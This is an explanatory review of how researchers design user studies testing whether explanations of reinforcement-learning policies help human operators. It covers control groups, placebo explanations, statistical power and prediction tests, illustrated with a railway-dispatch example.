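# Do explanations help operators understand AI decisions? User studies of explained and unexplained reinforcement-learning policies

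## Learned policies, explanations and the operator's task

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to show people why a system that learned by trial and error acts as it does. Its methods range from coloured overlays on a screen to plain sentences, and its intended audience includes people who supervise automation in railway control centres, air traffic control rooms, power grids and vehicles. Many methods exist, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers, but tests with people are scarcer. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers routinely evaluate explanations without consulting potential users, and that those who do recruit participants tend to ask how well they feel they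 understand. Such self-reports can mislead, because a supervisor can feel well informed and still make the wrong decision.

### A train at a junction

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts, by letting it try things in an environment (usually a simulator) and scoring the results. For example, *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained to reschedule trains after breakdowns in Flatland, an open-source railway simulator. Each train has its own agent, which picks one of three actions at a switch: follow the planned path, deviate to another route, or stop and wait.

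The state is the situation when the agent chooses an action, such as where the train is, which tracks are free and what else is moving. The agent usually receives only part of this information. The reward is a number the agent gets after each step, and it encodes what the designers want. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Training adjusts the policy towards the highest total reward over the whole run, which may mean accepting a loss at an earlier step.

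Suppose a passenger train reaches a switch just before a stretch of single track, and a late freight train may be coming the other way. Let the reward be minus one for every minute that any train in the network loses. With invented figures, the actions compare like this:

- Stopping costs this train 4 minutes and delays nobody else, so the total is −4.
- Deviating takes 7 minutes longer, so the total is −7.
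- Carrying on costs nothing if the line is clear, but in six cases out of ten the two trains block each other and the network loses 15 minutes. The average is 0.6 × (−15) = −9.

These totals are Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for this step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight (the example sets it to 1). An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value stops the train.

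In Q-learning, a common method, the agent learns these numbers by starting with a guess and correcting it after every attempt. If the guess for carrying on is −2 and one attempt ends in a 15-minute blockage, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the guess a tenth of the way to −15, which makes it −3.3. After thousands of attempts, it hovers around −9. Other methods don't use learned Q-values. Castagna and colleagues, for instance, trained their networks to copy the moves of a search program that looked ahead in the simulator.

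### Why the policy comes without reasons

A busy railway has far too many states for a table of Q-values, so a neural network replaces the table. The network that Castagna and colleagues use for routing takes three lists of 53 numbers, one for the train itself and two for trains it might run into. It turns each list into 512 new numbers, mixes them, joins them into one list of 1,536 and passes that list through three more layers to choose a move.

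An engineer can print every number in the network. The network is still opaque, because none of the numbers carries a label such as "late freight train ahead" and because training adjusted them to produce good moves, not to give reasons. Q-values, where they exist, help only a little. A value of −4 for stopping and −9 for carrying on shows that stopping is better by five minutes, but not that the freight train is the reason. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an everyday case in which a navigation agent sends a driver on a strange route, perhaps as a precaution against congestion, and the driver cannot tell whether the route is a mistake.

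Judging a system by its results works tolerably well when the system classifies one thing at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that flags bleeding in head scans. A senior radiologist can look at the same scan and say whether there is blood, because the case has a right answer that does not depend on what the tool does next.

The train at the junction has no such label. On four days in ten the freight train is nowhere near and the passengers wait for nothing, although stopping was still the better bet. On the other six the freight train passes without incident, and nobody sees the blockage that the wait prevented. Castagna and colleagues point out that a delay that helps the whole network can look like a poor choice locally. Its value also depends on what this agent and all the others do at later switches. Gyevnar and Towers note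 that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so nobody can review them one at a time. Operators in a control room also can't rewind and try the other action, as a researcher with a simulator can.

### What the operator does with a recommendation

An operator is a person responsible for supervising, approving or overriding an automated system while it works. The operator's share of the work varies. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements for railways, air traffic and power grids. In the first, the system only informs and suggests, and a person carries out every action. In the second, the person and the system share the work, and the person can accept, reject or modify the system's specific advice. In the third, the system operates alone until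 a fault forces the human to take back control.

Even when a system only advises, the operator can do more than accept or reject its recommendation. According to Gaube and colleagues, an air traffic controller can accept a recommendation, override it, change part of it, check it with a pilot or supervisor, switch off the function and go back to manual procedures, or pass the problem to technical staff.

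These choices draw on different knowledge. A dispatcher who wants to cut the four-minute wait to two has to know that the hold is there because of a freight train, and when that train will clear the single track. A dispatcher who takes over after the system has crashed needs to know where the trains are, and has little use for the system's reasons. She often doesn't know where they are, because people who work with automation are slower to notice problems and then to understand them, which human-factors researchers call being out of the loop. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report on people working with AI in military operations, more reliable automation makes this worse, since its operators are less likely to be aware of critical information when they have to step in.

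Gaube and colleagues argue that operators can intervene only if they understand that action is necessary and have the control to carry it out. This also limits what explanations can do. Even a perfect explanation of the agent's decision would not help a dispatcher intervene if they had only ten seconds to respond or no authority to refuse.

### Mental models and explanations

A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. Operators form one whether or not anyone explains the system to them. A dispatcher who sees the agent hold a passenger train before the single track for a late freight train may conclude that it holds trains whenever oncoming traffic is late, or that it favours freight. Both models fit what she saw, but they lead to different predictions when the late oncoming train carries passengers. She may learn which is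 right if she watches for long enough. The argument for explanations is that they should help her learn this sooner, or in situations too rare to learn from by watching.

Explanations differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as this hold at this switch. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole, for instance by setting out when it holds trains in general. Saulières adds a level in between, the explanation of a particular sequence of events. Six forms of explanation recur in the user studies, and at the junction they would look roughly like this:

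- A saliency map colours the parts of the input, here perhaps the single track and the freight train, that most affected the decision.
- Reward bars split the expected future reward of each action into its parts, such as minutes of delay and risk of blockage.
- A decision tree lays out the policy as a series of yes-or-no questions ("Is the single track free?") that end in an action.
- Example clips replay selected moments of the agent at work.
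- A causal account follows the chain of effects: stopping here keeps the single track free, which lets the freight train clear it, which prevents a blockage.
- A written rationale gives a reason in words, such as "Holding four minutes for late freight".

Any of these can be wrong about the policy. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reports what produced the decision. If the agent stopped because of the freight train and the rationale on the screen reads "Holding to keep a passenger connection", the rationale is plausible to railway staff but unfaithful. It also misleads the dispatcher about later decisions, because they will now expect a hold whenever there is a connection to keep. Decision trees can have the same problem. Some trees are the policy itself, but others are simplified copies of a neural network, and these are wrong about the policy wherever they disagree with the network.

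A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful either. A printout of all 1,536 numbers would faithfully record one stage of the computation, but it would not help a dispatcher understand the decision.

### Understanding, awareness and trust

Researchers credit explanations with several benefits, three of which are easy to confuse. Understanding the policy means having a mental model good enough to predict what the agent will do and say what goal it is pursuing. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening in the agent's environment, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help people reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust makes people more inclined to follow the system's advice, but following it is a behaviour and separate from trust itself.

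The National Academies treat mental models as fairly stable and situation awareness as needing constant updating. The committee therefore argues that in fast operations, explanations are mostly retrospective and improve the operator's mental model for next time, while decisions in the moment depend on displays that show what the system is doing now. The National Academies also record a dissenting view that people in demanding military settings may have no attention to spare for examining the system while it runs, so they have to get the information in training, in briefings or in a review afterwards. If either view is right, an explanation shown during a busy shift could teach the operator something about the policy but make her less aware of the current situation.

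A train dispatcher can understand an agent well and still approve a bad recommendation. Suppose she can predict that the agent will hold trains before the single track when oncoming traffic is late, and she knows that it works only from the positions in its data feed. While she is reading the explanation of such a hold, a train breaks down two junctions away, and she misses it. The feed is slow and has not registered the breakdown either, so the agent recommends sending a train towards the blocked line. Because she has approved forty good recommendations since the start of her shift, she approves this one too.

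The operator would score well on a quiz about the policy and would rate her trust in it highly, with forty good reasons. But she had lost awareness of the traffic, which mattered most on this occasion, because anyone who had seen the breakdown and knew about the feed would have refused. A colleague might have the opposite problem. He knows the position of every train but has no idea why the agent holds any of them, so he distrusts it and overrides a hold that would have prevented a blockage.

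So a gain in one of these outcomes doesn't establish a gain in another. Trust requires the most caution, because the National Academies warn that explanations can increase both trust and over-reliance even when they give the reader no meaningful new information. Operators who are more confident after reading explanations may not have improved on any other outcome.

Studies also need to compare operators who receive explanations with operators who only watch the same policy, because the second group still learns from seeing what the agent does hour after hour. The test is whether operators who receive explanations predict the policy better, understand the situation more accurately, and more often follow or overrule the system at the right moments.

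## Setting up a fair comparison with an unexplained policy

Researchers can compare explained and unexplained policies in two ways. In a display comparison, everyone works with the same policy and one group also sees an explanation of it, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance comes from the explanation. In a system comparison, one group works with a policy simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree, and another with a different policy that nobody can read, usually a neural network. The two policies also act differently, and one may be better at the job, so a difference between the groups may not come from being able to read the policy.

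### Separating the explanation from the policy

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons in one experiment, reported in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. They split 50 people into five groups of ten to play Overcooked-AI, a video game in which a person and an agent cook soups together. One group could study their partner's decision tree between rounds. A second group played with the same tree but never saw it, and a third played with a neural network. In the other two groups, the tree could change between rounds. The network was the better player from the start. In the larger kitchen, it averaged 295 points with its simulated training partner, while the tree averaged 171.

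People who played with the network outscored people who could read the tree. On its own, that result would suggest that explanations hurt the team. But showing the tree brought no measurable gain or loss compared with hiding it, so the explanation can't account for the gap. The arithmetic is:

visible tree − network = (visible tree − hidden tree) + (hidden tree − network)

The difference between the visible and hidden trees is the effect of the explanation, and the difference between the hidden tree and the network is the effect of the policy. Comparing the visible tree directly with the network gives only the sum of the two effects.

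*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), a study of driving policies, reports that people worked out the output of a decision tree more easily and quickly than that of a neural network. They did no better with the tree as a diagram than with the same tree written out as a paragraph. This suggests that trees are easier than networks to work through by hand, but nobody received an explanation of the network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of using a different kind of policy.

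If operators will supervise a network, a study that explains it with a simplified copy has to score participants' predictions against the network's own actions, because the copy may act differently. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that play video games. In a game about landing a spacecraft, one tree picked the same action as its network in 78% of situations but earned only 45.6% of the network's score. Their 50-person user study used Ms. Pac-Man, where the tree's score nearly equalled the network's. Participants read the tree, worked out which action it would choose, and earned a point if they were right. The study had no group without a tree, and it did not test whether participants could predict the network's actions.

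The cleanest way to make the comparison fair is to hold behaviour constant. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with the help of a pricing formula. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or all eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. The researchers built the two versions to agree and, with one exception, picked apartments for which both gave the same rounded price, so all four groups received the same advice.

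Holding behaviour constant is harder with a learned policy, because one different choice at a switch changes all the traffic after it. Matching average scores isn't enough, because two agents can cause the same number of minutes of delay a day, one by holding passenger trains and the other by diverting freight, and one may be much easier to predict. Researchers can replay recorded episodes in which both agents made the same choices, but then participants can't intervene.

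The alternative is to cross the two factors, with four groups that use a visible tree, a hidden tree, an explained network and an unexplained network. This design measures the effect of an explanation separately for each policy. Paleja and colleagues had all of these groups except the explained network. A plain system comparison is still right for a railway choosing between two products, provided the winner's success is credited to the whole product.

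### What the control group sees

The control group has to see everything except the explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people to judge from photographs whether a plate of food contained more than a given percentage of fat. People answered 46% of the questions correctly alone, 68% with recommendations from a simulated AI, and 74% when the recommendations were explained. Without the middle condition, the explanations would have appeared to add 28 percentage points instead of six. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, find this flaw in a well-known experiment with five anaesthetists, which compared explained warnings with no warnings.

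In a study of a policy, the control group should also watch the agent for as many episodes as the explained group does, and both groups need the same facts about the situation. A dispatcher who reads "Holding four minutes for late freight" learns why the agent stopped, but also learns that a freight train is late. If the control group's screen doesn't show the late train, the explained group may do better because it knows more about the traffic. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by showing all eight facts about each apartment to everyone, including participants whose formula used only two of them.

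Explanations also add text, which can change how people behave regardless of its content. A placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no new information, controls for this. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used recommended moves to teach chess tactics. One group read informative comments such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", another read placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the control group saw only the moves.

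During practice, the placebo group scored significantly higher than the control group. When the help stopped, the placebo group's average score fell by 21%, while the informed group's rose by 2%. A researcher who had compared only the placebo and control groups, and only during practice, would have concluded that the placebo worked.

In the same experiment, the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared. The control group therefore had fewer interruptions, which mattered because the score counted seconds as well as moves. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that annoyance at the blurring hid some of the differences they expected. Pauses and animations should be the same in every group.

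Writing a good placebo explanation takes some skill. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) swapped real explanations of energy forecasts between cases, which keeps the length and style. The same method can be used with people, although the study's results don't transfer to them because its judges were language models. At the junction, a swapped explanation might mention a freight train on a day when there isn't one, which would mislead the dispatcher and make the genuine explanation look better than it is. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave professional fraud analysts explanations made of random or irrelevant details, such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp, and the analysts noticed and rated the information poorly. "Holding because this gives the best expected result" is a safer placebo because it is true and adds no information.

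### Choosing the scenarios

If the agent always does what anyone would do, participants will predict its actions correctly with or without an explanation, so the explanation can't improve their predictions. Gyevnar and Towers list easy guessing among the weaknesses of asking people to predict the agent's next action. To address this, researchers can run a pilot study in which they ask people who have never seen the agent what they would do in each situation, then keep enough situations in which the agent does something else.

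The scenarios also need to include AI errors, because a difference between explanations can appear only when the AI is wrong. In the food experiment, the simulated AI was wrong on six of 24 plates. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People did about equally well with photographs (78%) and ingredients (81%) when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they scored 63% with photographs and only 48% with ingredients.

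Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which their formula overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers showed this apartment last because people trust a model less after seeing it fail, which would have affected their answers to the other questions. However, participants were also more tired by then, so the effects of tiredness and the model's error are hard to separate. Buçinca and colleagues instead spread the errors through the session, at the same positions for everyone.

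How often failures occur also matters. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested explanations with three fraud analysts on real online purchases, half of which were fraudulent. Accuracy improved with explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts at the true fraud rate of 15%, and the improvement disappeared. They also changed the measure of success and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, so the fraud rate may not fully explain the difference. But an operator who expects half the recommendations to be wrong will read explanations differently from one who has just approved forty good ones in a row. Where real failures are very rare, a workable compromise is to run a long block at a realistic failure rate, then add a few planned failures and analyse them separately.

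### Participants, order and training

Each participant can work in one condition (a between-subjects design) or in several (a within-subjects design). A within-subjects design needs fewer participants because it compares each person with themselves, but what they learn from an explanation carries over to the unexplained condition. For example, a dispatcher who has read why the agent holds trains will still know the reason after the explanation is removed.

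Counterbalancing, in which half of the participants start with each condition, spreads practice and fatigue evenly. It can't remove this kind of carry-over, because participants take knowledge from the explained condition to the unexplained one but not the other way. It works better for comparing two formats, as in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where participants saw summaries of a policy as charts and as animations in random order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compares a new explanation with an older one. Such a comparison can show which explanation is better, but not whether either is better than watching the policy without one.

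The fraud experiment had only three analysts, which made an order problem unavoidable. All three saw the raw data first, then the model's score, then one explanation method after another, ending with the random and irrelevant explanations. They spent 67 seconds per case with the first explanation method and 56 with random explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then.

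Before the test, participants should show that they understood the task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues required participants to answer a question about the model before continuing. Buçinca and colleagues asked what colour the sky is, which catches people who aren't reading but doesn't test comprehension. Checks should cover only material that every group has seen. Removing people afterwards for poor performance is riskier, because the explanation may have affected their performance. In the chess study, the researchers discarded unfinished, slow and error-filled attempts at the test puzzles. This removed 31% of the control group and 32% of the informed group but only 19% of the placebo group, which made the groups less comparable than they were after random assignment.

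Researchers have to choose whether both groups train for the same number of episodes or the same number of minutes. If the episodes are equal, the group given explanations trains for longer because it also has to read them. If the minutes are equal, that group sees less of the agent's behaviour. Equal minutes suit a study of how to use a fixed amount of training time, while equal episodes suit a study of whether explanations add anything to experience. Researchers should report both episodes and minutes.

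Researchers should also preregister the study, which means publishing the hypotheses, main outcome, exclusion rules, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues preregistered their prediction that people would follow a simple, visible formula more closely than a complex, hidden one. They found no such difference, and because the prediction was public, readers can see that they did not switch to a more favorable outcome.

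### Real tasks and proxy tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation has the intended users do the real task or part of it, such as dispatchers rescheduling trains in their own training simulator.
- Human-grounded evaluation has people, often without expertise, do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as predicting the agent's next move from a video.
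- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. A computed score stands in for them, such as the share of situations in which a tree agrees with the network it copies.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend computed scores for types of explanation that have already worked with people, and for methods too immature to justify a user study. At the application level, they also suggest comparing with explanations that people write, which for a dispatcher might mean a note from an experienced colleague. They leave open which simple tasks preserve the important features of the real task.

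Buçinca and colleagues tested one such link with their plates of food. In a proxy task, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with explained recommendations. People doing the proxy task trusted the AI more when it showed photographs, and 62% preferred that version. In the real task, 63% preferred the list of ingredients and people trusted the AI more with it, although photographs helped them catch more errors. Prediction accuracy in the proxy task was 64% with either explanation, so it did not reflect the advantage of photographs in catching errors.

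They suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while people with a decision to make may skip it. Consistent with this, when 11 people in a small follow-up did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. The evidence is limited because the participants were crowdworkers, the AI was simulated, and each judgement was independent of the others, unlike the choices of a policy.

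Later work supports the warning about ratings more strongly than the one about proxy tasks. With one explanation method, the fraud analysts said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they saw only the model's score. Yet explanations made them slower overall and didn't reduce the money lost to wrong decisions. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people when to claim a US state pension. People given informative explanations made smaller errors on the test than those given placebo explanations, but the groups were equally satisfied.

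Amarasinghe and colleagues agree with Buçinca and colleagues about proxy tasks but did not run one themselves. The apartment experiments are older but provide better evidence because the same people did both tasks. Those who saw the simple formula were best at predicting its output but no better at using it, and seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment.

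Prediction tests are still useful because they directly test whether someone has an accurate mental model of the agent, though they are a poor measure of how well that person makes decisions. A study can rely on prediction to show that explanations improve understanding, but participants have to supervise the agent if the study is also meant to show that explanations improve supervision.

### The statistical model

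Forty people who each answer 20 questions produce 800 answers, but not 800 independent pieces of evidence. Some people are good at everything and some scenarios are easy for everyone. A mixed-effects model accounts for both. For person i and scenario j in a between-subjects study, it can take this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁Eᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + wⱼEᵢ

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and Eᵢ is 1 if the person saw explanations and 0 if not. β₀ sets the level without explanations, and β₁ is the average effect of having them. The other terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from a wider population. Of these, uᵢ is the person's ability, vⱼ is the easiness of the scenario, and wⱼ is the difference between the explanation's effect in that scenario and its average effect. A within-subjects study adds a term for how much each person benefits.

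Researchers are often tempted to leave out the scenario terms because doing so makes results look more certain. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* argues that ordinary sample-size calculations fail here because they ignore variation between the materials participants respond to. With a fixed set of scenarios, adding participants eventually stops helping, because no number of participants can show whether an explanation that worked at three junctions works at others.

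More than a thousand people took part in the first experiment, but the result about correcting mistakes depends heavily on the three-bathroom apartment. For the other unusual apartment, seeing the formula had no clear effect on how far people departed from the model's price, although people who saw it priced the apartment less accurately. The next two experiments recruited new people but used the same apartments. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, a replication should draw new materials as well as new people, and often more of them.

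### How many people

Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. The number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, 0.84 to a power of 80%, and d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of people's scores. For d = 0.5, a medium-sized effect, n = 2 × 7.85 / 0.25 = 62.8, or 63 people per group and 126 in all.

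The Overcooked study had ten people per group. By the same formula, the smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting was d = 1.25. It had only about a one in five chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation, so its finding that showing the tree brought no benefit does little to rule out a benefit of that size.

Asking whether explanations help experts and novices differently takes far more people. The quantity of interest is now a difference between two differences:

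(explained experts − unexplained experts) − (explained novices − unexplained novices)

Four averages contribute random error instead of two, which doubles the variance. If the benefits differ by half a standard deviation, each cell needs 4 × 7.85 / 0.25 = 125.6 people, rounded up to 126. That makes 504 people in total, 252 of them experts. If the benefits differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, each cell needs 503 people.

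A control centre with 20 qualified dispatchers cannot supply 252. Recruiting more novices would not solve this, because with ten experts in each cell the smallest detectable difference stays above 1.25 standard deviations however many novices take part. A small study should therefore report the range of effects consistent with its data. Lukassen and colleagues did this by deciding in advance which effects would be too small to matter. In one of their tests the explanations made no significant difference, but they could not conclude that the effect was negligible, because only 35% of the estimated probability fell within the range they had set as too small to matter.

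More scenarios per person help up to a point. Suppose that with four scenarios each, half of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between people and half from chance variation in individual answers. Longer tests shrink only the chance part. For the same underlying benefit, and if it is equal in every scenario, the requirement falls like this:

| Scenarios per person | People per group |
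|---|---|
| 4 | 63 |
| 16 | 40 |
| 64 | 34 |
| No limit | 32 |

The sixty-four scenarios also have to differ from one another. If they were all versions of the same hold at the same junction, the study would measure precisely how people handle that hold, but not how they handle other situations.

Amarasinghe and colleagues relied almost entirely on repetition, with three analysts and 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. They randomly assigned transactions rather than analysts to conditions because they had so few analysts. The results are fairly precise for those three people, but the sample is too small to show how much analysts in general vary.

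With a dozen or so operators, a crossover design with two policies makes better use of them. Each operator supervises one policy with explanations and a different policy without them. Half get explanations for policy A and half for policy B, and the order also varies. Each operator then serves as their own control, and no one has to supervise a policy without explanations after already seeing it explained. General habits still carry over, such as looking for late freight trains after reading about them, so the two policies should respond to different things. They should also be about equally hard to predict.

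## Testing whether people understand the policy

Gyevnar and Towers would rather measure what an explanation enables dispatchers to do than ask them whether they understand the agent, although asking is quickest. They argue that ratings record opinions, which vary with the wording of the question and with who answers it. Researchers then call an explanation successful because participants liked it, without having tested it on the task or the audience they built it for. An explanation that helps a developer trace a fault may not help a dispatcher decide whether to trust a hold.

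Some researchers have proposed tests with right answers. People who inspect an agent can be asked, for example, to predict its next action, its overall goal or an intermediate goal, or to work out what change in the situation would lead to a different action. For people who work alongside an agent, the tests include the team's score and how often person and agent get in each other's way. A team's score also depends on how well the agent plays, so the prediction tests are a better measure of understanding. Other researchers ask people to choose the better of two agents, find a fault or describe the policy in their own words.

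### Predicting what the agent will do

In forward prediction, people see a situation and say what the agent will do next. A dispatcher looking at the junction would predict whether the agent will stop, deviate or carry on. Researchers can easily check the answer by running the policy in the same situation. They can also ask people to predict the next few actions, or the action the agent rates worst.

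Participants can pass a test without understanding the policy if the explanation contains the answer, as "Holding four minutes for late freight" does. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes a procedure that prevents this. Its models classified film reviews and income records, but the procedure would also work for a policy. Participants studied 16 examples of the model's output and predicted its output for other cases. Then they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again, so no explanation appeared beside a test question. The researchers balanced the cases that the model got right and wrong, so people couldn't score well just by giving the correct label. They also made people answer every question, because otherwise an explanation that applied to only a few cases would have looked better than it was.

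People can score well with a wrong mental model. The dispatcher who wrongly believes that the agent favours freight will correctly predict every hold for a late freight train. The test can also be too hard to show differences in understanding. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports that when an agent in a strategy game made counter-intuitive choices, no group, with or without explanations, beat the 25% expected from guessing.

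The test questions also have to be about the agent. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen a few steps later in a match. The players got eight of eight answers right with a causal graph of the agent's strategy and four of eight without it. But what happens in a match also depends on the opponent, and good players can predict some of it from knowing the game. The graph also replaced the option to scroll back through the match, so the explanation wasn't the only difference between the conditions. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as exploratory.

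### Predicting what it would do instead

In a counterfactual prediction task, participants predict what the agent would do if some detail were different. For example, asking the dispatcher what the agent would do if the late freight train were a passenger train would expose the dispatcher's mistaken belief that the agent favours freight.

In Hase and Bansal's version, people see a case, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited case. Gyevnar and Towers instead ask participants what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Participants pick from a list of changes or edit a simulated scene. Proving that a change is the smallest that works takes a lot of computation. The test is also unsuitable for explanations that show an altered scene, since these give participants the answer.

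Forward and counterfactual prediction may draw on different knowledge. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods. One, which compared each case with a typical example, raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 63%, but did not raise it on forward questions. This was the only significant result among ten comparisons (five methods and two tests), though. Even if no method had any effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time.

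### Identifying the goal

A person can predict an agent's individual actions without knowing what goal they serve. In a goal-identification test, researchers train several agents in the same environment, each with a different reward, and ask people which goal a given agent is pursuing. On a railway, one agent might minimise total delay, another missed connections and a third energy use. The researchers know the correct answer because they chose each agent's reward.

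The test requires a separate agent for each goal, and it can't assess explanations that state the goal. It can also mark a reasonable answer wrong, because agents with different goals often do the same thing. An agent that protects connections and an agent that minimises delay may both hold the train at the junction, so a participant can't identify the agent's goal from that action alone. Researchers can ask about intermediate goals instead, such as clearing the single track, but Gyevnar and Towers warn that these have no agreed definition and that researchers may have to label them by hand.

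In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts, and gave each agent a different reward. Participants saw five moments of each agent's play and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. People who saw only the moments and the agent's actions averaged 0.8 points out of 3. Picking one or two objects at random would earn about 0.3, so they had learned something from watching alone. Those who also saw generated images of how each scene might have looked if the agent had chosen a different action averaged 1.65, about twice as much.

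The difficulty of such a test depends on which agents it includes. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants matched a summary of a policy to one of three videos, which showed a goal-directed agent, a short-sighted agent and a random agent. A random agent is easy to recognize, so participants can pick it out without learning much about how the other two decide.

### Choosing the better agent

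A railway buying software may only need to know which of two agents is better. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, asked 74 people to pick the better of two agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. There were three agents, with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000, and the right answer for each pair was the one with the higher average. One group watched separate clips of each agent's most important moments. The other group watched situations in which the two agents chose different actions, and identified the better agent significantly more often in all three pairs.

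In the group with separate clips, some people rejected the best agent because it seemed, in one participant's words, "very indecisive". Amitai and Amir suspect that this was due to a single clip in which the frog hopped between logs. The test's results therefore depend heavily on which clips people see. People can also do well on the test by recognising good play without knowing the reasons for it.

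Asking people which agent is better requires a specific measure of performance. Huber and colleagues asked which of two agents would score more points and which would survive longer. People who saw generated images had understood more about each agent's strategy than people who didn't, but they were no better at choosing between the agents. Knowing what an agent pays attention to may not be enough to judge how well it will do.

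### Finding a fault

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson and colleagues trained an agent to play the shooting game Space Invaders without seeing its own ship. It scored almost as well as a normal agent. Sixty people watched both agents play, then said which one was malfunctioning and what it couldn't see. They answered again after studying explanations.

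Half of the participants saw generated images of how the scene would have to change for the agent to act differently. The share who identified the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90%. Nobody had named the fault before seeing the explanations, but 60% named it afterwards. The other half saw the most similar real moments from past games in which the agent had acted differently. The share of this group who identified the faulty agent fell from 63% to 47%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and 17% named the fault. Random guessing would get both the agent and the fault right 12.5% of the time.

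The study shows that an explanation can reveal a fault that people miss when they watch the agent. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately chose a fault that was hard to see. They rejected obvious faults, such as blindness to half the screen, which kept the agent in the other half. The method was also well suited to revealing the chosen fault, since the images generated for the faulty agent never changed the ship's position. And nobody answered twice without an explanation in between, so the study can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of a second attempt.

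A test of whether people can find faults in a policy needs to penalise false alarms, because otherwise a dispatcher who reports every hold as a fault would get full marks. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) therefore measured both the share of abnormal decisions that people found and the share of their reports that were mistaken. A stricter test is whether people can tell when a fault will occur, since an operator who knows what triggers a fault can watch for it. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a simulated car changed its behaviour after a trigger, such as being in a certain lane, and participants had to pick the trigger from four options. That experiment had only 13 participants.

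### Describing the policy in words

Multiple-choice questions can only detect misunderstandings that researchers thought of. Participants may reveal others if they describe how the agent decides, such as a belief that it holds trains to save energy. Researchers can score these descriptions with a rubric. Anderson and colleagues awarded 25% for each of four basic concepts, added a little for finer points, and deducted for errors. For *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), the agent's creator chose the concepts and gave wrong ones negative weights. Without deductions, participants could score well by listing every rule they could think of.

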